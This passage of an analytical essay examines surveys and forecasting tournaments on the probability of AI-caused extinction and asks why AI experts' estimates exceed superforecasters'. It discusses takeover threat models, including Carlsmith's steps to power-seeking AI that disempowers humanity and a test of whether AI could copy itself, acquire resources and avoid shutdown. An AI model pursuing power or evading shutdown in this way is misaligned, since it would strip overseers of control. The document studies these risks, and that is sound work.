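| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms humans is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

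Any disaster that comes from failing to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI, so the estimate for it (10%) should not be higher than the 5% in the first row. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of control may have reminded one group of a way things could go wrong. We can't conclude much from small differences between surveys if wording can double a median.

The researchers gave 5% for the next 100 years, which is no lower than the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. The researchers' question was broader, because it included disempowerment. If extinction accounts for 60% of their 5%, the two groups agree. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to account for only about 8%. The previous survey in the series took place in the summer of 2022, while the XPT was running, and had the same medians, 5% and 10%, on the two questions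 it shared with the 2023 survey, so the later date doesn't explain the result. Surveying people from a list instead of taking applicants therefore didn't produce the lower estimates that the selection explanation predicts.

Worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. The biggest difference was that people working in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Women and highly cited researchers also replied less often. These differences don't seem to have raised the median. The median was 5% for respondents from both industry and academia. People in Asia replied slightly less often than average, and respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall median.

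Public records don't show how worried someone is, so this check can't rule out selection by belief. Grace and colleagues also point out that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because their appendix counts 1,113 people who had given the subject either "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, about 40% of everyone who replied. The answers of the others are more informative. People who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% for those who had thought about it more. Even if the survey attracted far too many researchers with an interest in the subject, removing them would leave the median at about 5%. (The appendix also has a table in which 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome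 a probability above 10%. That can't be right if their median for the same outcome was 5%, as another table reports.)

The participation formula shows how strongly belief would have to affect replies for the true median among all these researchers to be 0.38%. The middle half of the answers to the first question spans 19 percentage points, probably from about 1% to 20%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 in log-odds. With that spread, a researcher who gives ten times the odds another does would have to be about three times as likely to reply. A response rate of 15% is low enough to allow this, but it is hard to see why a paid survey about AI progress would attract worried researchers so strongly, when even the response rate in industry differed from the average by less than a factor of two.

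Before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered payment to one of two random groups, and that group replied substantially more often. Payment should weaken selection by interest, so if such selection raises estimates, the paid group should also have given lower ones.

These results are now three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, and we can't infer a probability of extinction from a preference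 about pace.

### How LEAP chose its panel

LEAP provides more recent forecasts, from a smaller and more varied list. The organisers used citations, conference papers, work on leading models and jobs at prominent policy institutions to list 4,013 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). By late 2025, 280 of those people, or 7%, had completed at least one survey. The true response rate is higher if some people on the lists never got an invitation. The panel also included people from TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and others whom invitees had recommended, which brought the total to 339 experts.

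Joining LEAP is a much bigger commitment than answering one survey. Experts get $2,000 a year for about 12 surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Someone with little interest in forecasting AI has more reason to decline this than a single 15-minute survey that pays $50.

Murphy and colleagues also checked the people they invited for ties to effective altruism. They found ties among 14% of invitees and 28% of participants, so people with ties were about 2.4 times as likely to join as people without. They defined ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement and anyone who works on AI safety. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence for the composition claim, because it compares participants with the people who could have taken part. Staff of the leading AI labs were underrepresented, making up 18% of invitees but 8% of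 respondents.

The organisers correct for these differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They repeatedly adjust the weight of each person's answer until the panel resembles the invitees in age, experience, gender, education, continent, lab employment and ties to effective altruism. This cut the weighted share of people with effective altruism ties to 12%, but barely changed the forecasts in the first three surveys. The typical expert median didn't move, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. However, those surveys asked about AI's progress and adoption, on which people worried about AI may hardly differ from others.

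The effect of the extra effective altruists on the panel's catastrophe forecasts depends on why they joined. Suppose they joined because they enjoy forecasting or know the organisers, and that their odds of catastrophe are 3.7 times as high as other panellists', the same ratio as within Samotsvety. Their extra 14 percentage points would then raise the panel's odds by only about 20%, and the weights would remove this increase.

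Suppose instead that the people with ties to effective altruism joined because they were worried about AI, and that equally worried people without such ties were just as keen to join. Someone who gave odds of catastrophe ten times as high as another person's would then have been about 4.6 times as likely to join. If log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, a panel recruited this way would produce an estimate of 2% when the people on the list would give about 0.14%. Weighting by ties to effective altruism would correct very little of that difference, since most of the worried people would have no such ties.

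The truth is probably much closer to the harmless case. The invitation was to forecast AI's progress and effects in general, and forecasting is popular among effective altruists. The low response from lab staff, who are surely interested in AI, also suggests that spare time and other practical matters strongly affect who joins. Still, the same measured imbalance is compatible with either a negligible bias or an enormous one, and we can't tell which from the weights.

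LEAP's organisers recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of them. They invited 67, and 60 took part. With so few refusals, and the same standard deviation of 2, non-response could at most have doubled or halved the group's odds. But these superforecasters are volunteers too, because they chose to enter a forecasting tournament and have stayed in touch with the company. A superforecaster who lost interest, or who thinks long-range forecasts about AI are a waste of time, may never have been among the 67. The organisers don't reweight this group.

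### What the panel forecast in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations, superforecasters by about twice as much. The gap between the groups roughly halved.

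| LEAP question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI by 2040, asked in 2025 (average) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 (median) | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
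| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The two importance averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so the rise can't be due to newcomers. People who stayed for nine months may have been more interested in AI than those who left, but some of them still changed their minds.

The superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI, now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. Any remaining disagreement about catastrophe is therefore unlikely to come from superforecasters doubting that powerful AI will arrive. They are also more optimistic than the experts about its effects, even though they think a serious accident or attack is more likely.

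The last row of the table comes from the ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the XPT's gap has persisted. The panellists' written reasons suggest why estimates depend so much on severity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who believes that can, without contradiction, put the chance of a serious accident at 70% and the chance of a catastrophe near zero.

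The experts' forecasts can at least be compared with those from the XPT, which used the same threshold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no pace of progress is assumed.

| AI catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
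| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The LEAP experts' estimate for 2050 is about halfway, in log-odds, between those of the XPT's experts and its superforecasters. This is the best evidence so far that the XPT's recruitment raised its expert forecasts. AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026, which one would expect to raise estimates, but the LEAP experts' estimate was lower than the XPT experts'. LEAP also counts economists and policy researchers as experts, but that probably doesn't explain the lower estimate. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found statistically significant differences between types of expert in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce.

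The forecasts for 2030 fit this less well, because they are almost the same even though the LEAP experts had four fewer years in which a catastrophe could happen. Perhaps rapid progress made the near term look more dangerous and cancelled out the effect of better sampling.

It is also odd that LEAP's experts gave lower figures than the XPT's while Grace's researchers did not. Differences in how the surveys were run may partly explain this. LEAP gives its panellists background information, requests written reasons and asks only five or six questions at a time. Grace's respondents completed a long and varied survey in about 15 minutes, and a quick answer to a question about extinction is likely to be a round number such as 5%.

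### The public and the safety leaders

The form of a question can greatly change the public's answers. In the experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, a change in form lowered the public's median for extinction from AI from 2% to one in 30 million, although nobody had joined or left the group. The odds fell by a factor of about 600,000. In log-odds, that is more than six times the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

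The second version of the question also asked for odds instead of a percentage, so the list of unlikely events may not be the only reason the answers differed. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may simply write 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage. If they can write "one in" any number, and have just seen some very large numbers, they may pick a large one without considering whether it should be a million or a billion. Neither figure is a good measure of what people believe if they weren't selected for being worried.

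This also affects the sampling test, because if asking for a percentage leads unworried people to answer 2% or 5%, adding more of them to a survey will barely lower its median, and the test will miss real selection. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show some of the same effect, though they expect technical training to reduce it. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so Grace and colleagues doubt that examples of rare events would have lowered the estimates drastically. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT both answered in percentages, so the format can explain the gap between them only if one group was more comfortable writing very small percentages.

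Leaders in AI safety are at the opposite extreme from the public, because organisers chose them for their work on the risk. In February 2026, before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question covered every cause, though most attendees presumably had AI mainly in mind.

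The safety leaders' lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among Grace's researchers. Suppose only the researchers at or above that median were invited to a summit. The median guest would then be at the survey's upper quartile, which was between 19% and 24%. Selection by belief can therefore raise the researchers' median from 5% to nearly the leaders' 25% without anyone changing their mind. This may not be what happened, because many of the leaders have spent years on the subject and some may have started out unconcerned. But selection alone could explain the gap, so the leaders' median is weak evidence that the risk is high.

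Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover happens to match the leaders' figure. Its forecasters came together mainly because of their records on other questions, so it is much harder to assume that they were filtered as strictly as the summit's participants.

### What a list leaves in place

Recruiting from a list removes some of the most obvious kinds of selection. Enthusiasts can't nominate themselves, and the organisers' friends get no special treatment unless the organisers also accept recommendations, as LEAP did. Without these kinds of selection, expert estimates for AI catastrophe by 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, at most about half of the way to the superforecasters' estimate, and estimates in Grace's survey did not fall. Selection when people apply may explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

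Sampling from a list doesn't remove selection into the field itself, which could push the estimates in Grace's survey up or down. People who think AI is a passing fad seldom become AI researchers, but people who think it will probably kill everyone may also refuse to. LEAP's policy experts come from institutions that its organisers judged important, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and Brookings and the Abundance Institute, which don't have that focus. A different choice of institutions could have produced a more or less worried panel, and we couldn't tell from the weights, because they only make the panel resemble the organisers' list.

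The larger weakness is that 85% of the researchers and around 93% of the people on LEAP's lists did not take part. LEAP could pay a few hundred randomly chosen nonparticipants well to answer a single question about AI catastrophe. Most would probably answer if it took two minutes, and comparing their median with the panel's 2% would show whether that estimate depends on who joined.

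## Whether study or forecasting skill explains the higher estimates

Better sampling removes at most about half of the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates, so something else probably contributes to it. Sceptics should become more worried as they learn the arguments if study raises estimates, and people with more accurate forecasting records should give higher estimates if skill does.

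### Sceptics who studied the arguments

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views, who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. To find 11 concerned participants, the institute started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and the effective altruism community. It expected each concerned participant to give a probability above 10%.

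The institute chose both groups for their answers, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how common either view is. The useful evidence is how much people changed their answers.

The sceptics did most of the studying. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Moderators also ran about 35 hour-long video calls between pairs of opponents, who had to summarise each other's views.

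Everyone forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank by 8%, and the rise in the sceptics' median accounts for only 3 of those 8 percentage points. That small rise may mean little, because five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and another corrected a typing error, while the group's mean fell.

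Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the stronger response to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

These results are evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments. Sceptics might still have heard them without taking them in, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group to list the best arguments on both sides. Each group described the other's case much as the other's own members did. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission is significant because the sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction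 would require many things to go wrong, and someone who has considered only that framing may well arrive at a lower estimate.

Another reply is that 80 hours is very little compared with a career in AI safety. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours, which is true, but nobody has tried it. If every 80 hours multiplied the median sceptic's odds by 1.2, as the first 80 did, the forecast would rise from 0.1% to about 1% after 1,000 hours. That is probably an overestimate, given how many sceptics lowered their forecasts, and it is still far below 20%.

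Newcomers may be easier to persuade. At the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. Hearing the arguments can therefore raise estimates, at least among people who chose to attend and answered again immediately afterwards. But the median odds rose only by a factor of 2.3, which would take a superforecaster from 0.38% to about 0.9%.

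### Changes of mind during the XPT

Between the first and last stages of the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The typical superforecaster did not become more worried after four months of contact with more worried people. The gap between the groups narrowed by about 18% in log-odds, entirely because the experts' median fell further. Dropout makes the experts' figure slightly less reliable.

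The XPT is a weaker test of whether study changes estimates than its length suggests, because AI was only one of several subjects. Scott Alexander thought that even a smart person could not absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. One participant, who had spent a lot of time on LessWrong, admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped because they had mostly forgotten that smart people could disagree. Another said that their group hardly argued at all. The institute designed the adversarial collaboration partly to answer such complaints, but its participants, who were better prepared and studied the question more, reached about as little agreement.

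Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in the XPT is less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. I don't think this is decisive, because even an unbiased person who expects powerful AI in the 2040s should give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

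The Wharton School's staff profile *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* includes the abstract of a 2025 journal article on two adversarial collaborations about AI risk. Neither group changed its long-term estimates. This resistance to changing views isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked 29 scholars about 13 such projects on various subjects. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated.

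### Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to review Joseph Carlsmith's report, which meant working step by step through one long argument for the risk. The review classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. In September 2022, working alone, they estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

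| Superforecasters | Number | Median | Gave 5% or more | Gave less than one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 10 | 0.15% | 3 | 3 |
| Non-experts | 11 | about 0.3% | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The counts for non-experts are uncertain because three of them didn't give one definite number (one answered "20% or around 0%"). The medians are too close, and the groups too small, to show that knowledge of AI lowers estimates, but they certainly don't show that it raises them. The AI experts gave more extreme answers than the non-experts, both high and low. If one of these experts had picked a team, the team's estimate could have depended heavily on which expert it was.

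Some of the high estimates also depended on how people combined the steps. Carlsmith's method multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones happen. Two of the AI experts gave overall estimates of 5% and 15%, although the probabilities they gave for the steps multiply to about 0.007% and 0.4%. They may have thought that multiplying many steps gives misleadingly low answers, a common objection to the method, or they may have lost track of their earlier answers.

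The reviewers then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined them, and everyone updated their forecasts for the last time in May 2023. The median rose to 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. The rise was proportionally larger than any in the adversarial collaboration and is the best evidence here that study can make sceptics more worried. But the group's membership had changed and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, so study may explain only part of the rise.

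| Step, by 2070, assuming the earlier steps | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically is feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
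| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% versus 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% versus 25%). So they accepted that people would probably build powerful systems that are hard to make safe, but doubted that the systems would get out of control on a large scale. People who hadn't followed the argument would be unlikely to answer this way. The last step also depends partly on values, since people can agree on what would happen to humanity but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

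Samotsvety's members had read and discussed the same report, and they gave takeover by 2100 a 25% chance. The superforecasters' closest figure is for disempowerment by 2070, which is 0.5% if calculated by multiplying their probabilities for the first five steps, or 2.5% if calculated by dividing their overall 1% by the 40% for the last step. Thirty extra years would raise either figure, but probably not to 25%. Two groups with strong records read the same argument and reached very different estimates, so reading it cannot be the main cause of the high estimate.

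### Prior belief and worldview

One would expect little movement if people had joined each group because of a belief they already held. Eight weeks of video calls won't usually change the mind of someone who has worried about AI for ten years, and perhaps built a career on it, or of a superforecaster who has heard many predictions of doom and remains unworried. But people would also keep their views if they disagreed about how the world works, and they could disagree about that however the organisers had recruited them.

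Rosenberg and colleagues found a lot of disagreement of this kind. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces the dispute to differences in people's premises. Such disagreements can persist in full even when people understand each other perfectly.

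One commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on AI. If they trust them only on AI, the supposed worldview could be special pleading for a conclusion they already liked. Another commenter replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. On this view, the position requires long arguments, whoever holds it. That seems right to me, but it doesn't make long arguments any more reliable.

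Some evidence suggests that the differences go beyond AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, which might reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. Selection by worldview could produce that correlation, but selection by worry about AI alone would not. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile and enjoys long chains of reasoning is more likely both to worry about AI and to enjoy effective altruism. Their worldview would explain their high estimate, and selection would explain why the group contains so many people like them.

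The groups also trusted different people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions in the study for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts. The difference could arise because people's estimates partly follow those of their friends, or equally because people sensibly listen to those whose judgement they have reason to trust.

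Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic at 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a one-in-ten chance of later rising above 1%, because their estimate today would then already have to be higher. So on the sceptics' own view, at most about one in ten of them should have ended up above 1%, whereas most should have if the arguments were as strong as the concerned group believed. The result therefore counts against the strength of the arguments, or at least against their power to persuade people like these sceptics, but it doesn't show how the concerned group came to believe them.

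The two groups had nearly agreed about a wider range of AI disasters over the next thousand years. For the same range before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics 7.6%, so widening the outcome while keeping the date fixed closed about two-thirds of the gap in log-odds. The groups disagreed most about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The sceptics gave the higher estimate for a large drop in wellbeing because people misuse AI, 4% against 2%, which a general reluctance to imagine AI going badly can't explain.

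### Skill at predicting other forecasts

The XPT used reciprocal scoring because nobody can score forecasts for 2100 in time. Under this method, each forecaster predicts the typical forecast of another group that is also trying to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for the truth, the best guess about the others' answer is the most accurate answer one can find.

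In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. It's much weaker evidence that the people who score best under it make the most reliable forecasts about extinction, because forecasters score well by predicting what a group thinks, and the group might be wrong.

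In the XPT, superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave extinction from AI a median probability of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If reciprocal scores measure skill, this suggests that better forecasters are less worried, which counts against skill as the explanation for the higher estimates.

However, forecasters may simply assume that others think as they do, as the most worried XPT participants seem to have done. Suppose a forecaster's guess about the superforecasters' median falls halfway, in log-odds, between the forecaster's own view and the actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 20% will guess 3%, and someone who believes 0.088% will guess 0.18%. The sceptic's guess is much closer, though neither forecaster has shown more insight into AI.

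This can't be the whole explanation. If sharing the majority's view were all that mattered, the best scorers would cluster around 0.38%, not a quarter of it. The way errors are measured could explain the difference. In percentage points, the sceptic's guess is off by only 0.2 and the worried forecaster's by 2.6, so a rule based on percentage points would penalise high guesses far more than low ones. If it kept all the superforecasters with above-median estimates out of the top ranks, the median of the rest would be about 0.1%, assuming a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. That is close to the observed 0.088% and requires no difference in skill.

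One could separate skill from agreement by ranking superforecasters only on how well they predicted the experts' 3% estimate, since sharing the typical superforecaster's view would not help with that prediction. Ranking them on unrelated subjects would separate the two less well, because people who see little risk from AI tend to see little risk elsewhere, so their own estimates would be close to the superforecasters' median on those subjects too.

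In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for top forecasters, who would predict one another's judgements. That makes sense if we already know who the top forecasters are, but the two sides dispute this for extinction from AI.

### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

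None of the near-zero correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was statistically significant. With 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been. Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and estimates of AI risk were that large, and the log-odds for extinction had a standard deviation of 2. A person who was one standard deviation more accurate would then give odds about 35% higher. A difference in accuracy of 0.18 standard deviations between groups would raise the odds by only about 5%. The AI experts' odds were eight times the superforecasters', so forecasting skill of the kind these questions measure doesn't explain the gap in the XPT.

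Forecasting skill might explain slightly more of Samotsvety's estimate, since the team has an exceptional record. On the same assumptions, a team three standard deviations more accurate than the typical participant would give about 0.9% where others gave 0.38%. If half the variation in scores was luck, which would hide part of the true relationship between accuracy and estimates, the figure could be about 1.3%. Both figures are far below Samotsvety's 25%, even allowing for the difference between takeover and extinction. The calculation assumes that the relationship is the same among exceptional forecasters as among typical ones, and no one has data on enough exceptional forecasters to check that.

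The 38 questions are also an odd test of who would foresee a catastrophe, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A person who always assumes that tomorrow will be like today would have done well on these questions, but would fail to predict an extinction in the year it happened.

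### Missed progress in AI

The groups were on par overall but differed clearly on AI. The institute examined the probability people had given to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). It did the same for gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

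| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. They had expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

The four results favour the experts' judgement, but they are hardly independent, since one general surprise about AI probably lies behind all of them. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1. If the results count as a single piece of evidence, the average ratio, a bit under three to one, is a better guide. Giving the experts three times the superforecasters' weight, instead of equal weight, would raise the log-odds average of the two groups' extinction forecasts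 from about 1.1% to 1.8%.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI did not extend to climate technology, where they were more wrong than the superforecasters, again because they expected faster progress. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth. If so, selection by interest would have made the experts look prescient about AI without any special insight.

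Still, the superforecasters' errors weaken the case for their 0.38% forecast. One reason to trust that forecast, despite their limited technical background, is that they're supposed to be good at judging how fast things change, but they underestimated how fast AI would progress. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is less time to prepare and there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. A superforecaster who had relied on slow progress should therefore give a higher estimate now than in 2022. On LEAP's questions about AI's importance, the superforecasters have indeed moved further than the experts.

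How much higher the estimates are depends on what forecasters think powerful AI would do. Asking both XPT groups to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 narrowed the gap between their estimates by only about a sixth in log-odds. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Part of the reason is that the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450 compared with the concerned group's 2045.

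Forecasters also disagree about whether fast progress makes catastrophe more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants how their estimates would change if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said an existential catastrophe would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Those who became less worried reasoned that people would have to control AI rather well to get so much useful work out of it. An AI enthusiast could have forecast MATH and MMLU scores very well while giving extinction a probability near zero.

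Evidence of dangerous behaviour would be more relevant than test scores. The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while a no would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. The median pair of opponents expected the answer, on average, to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.
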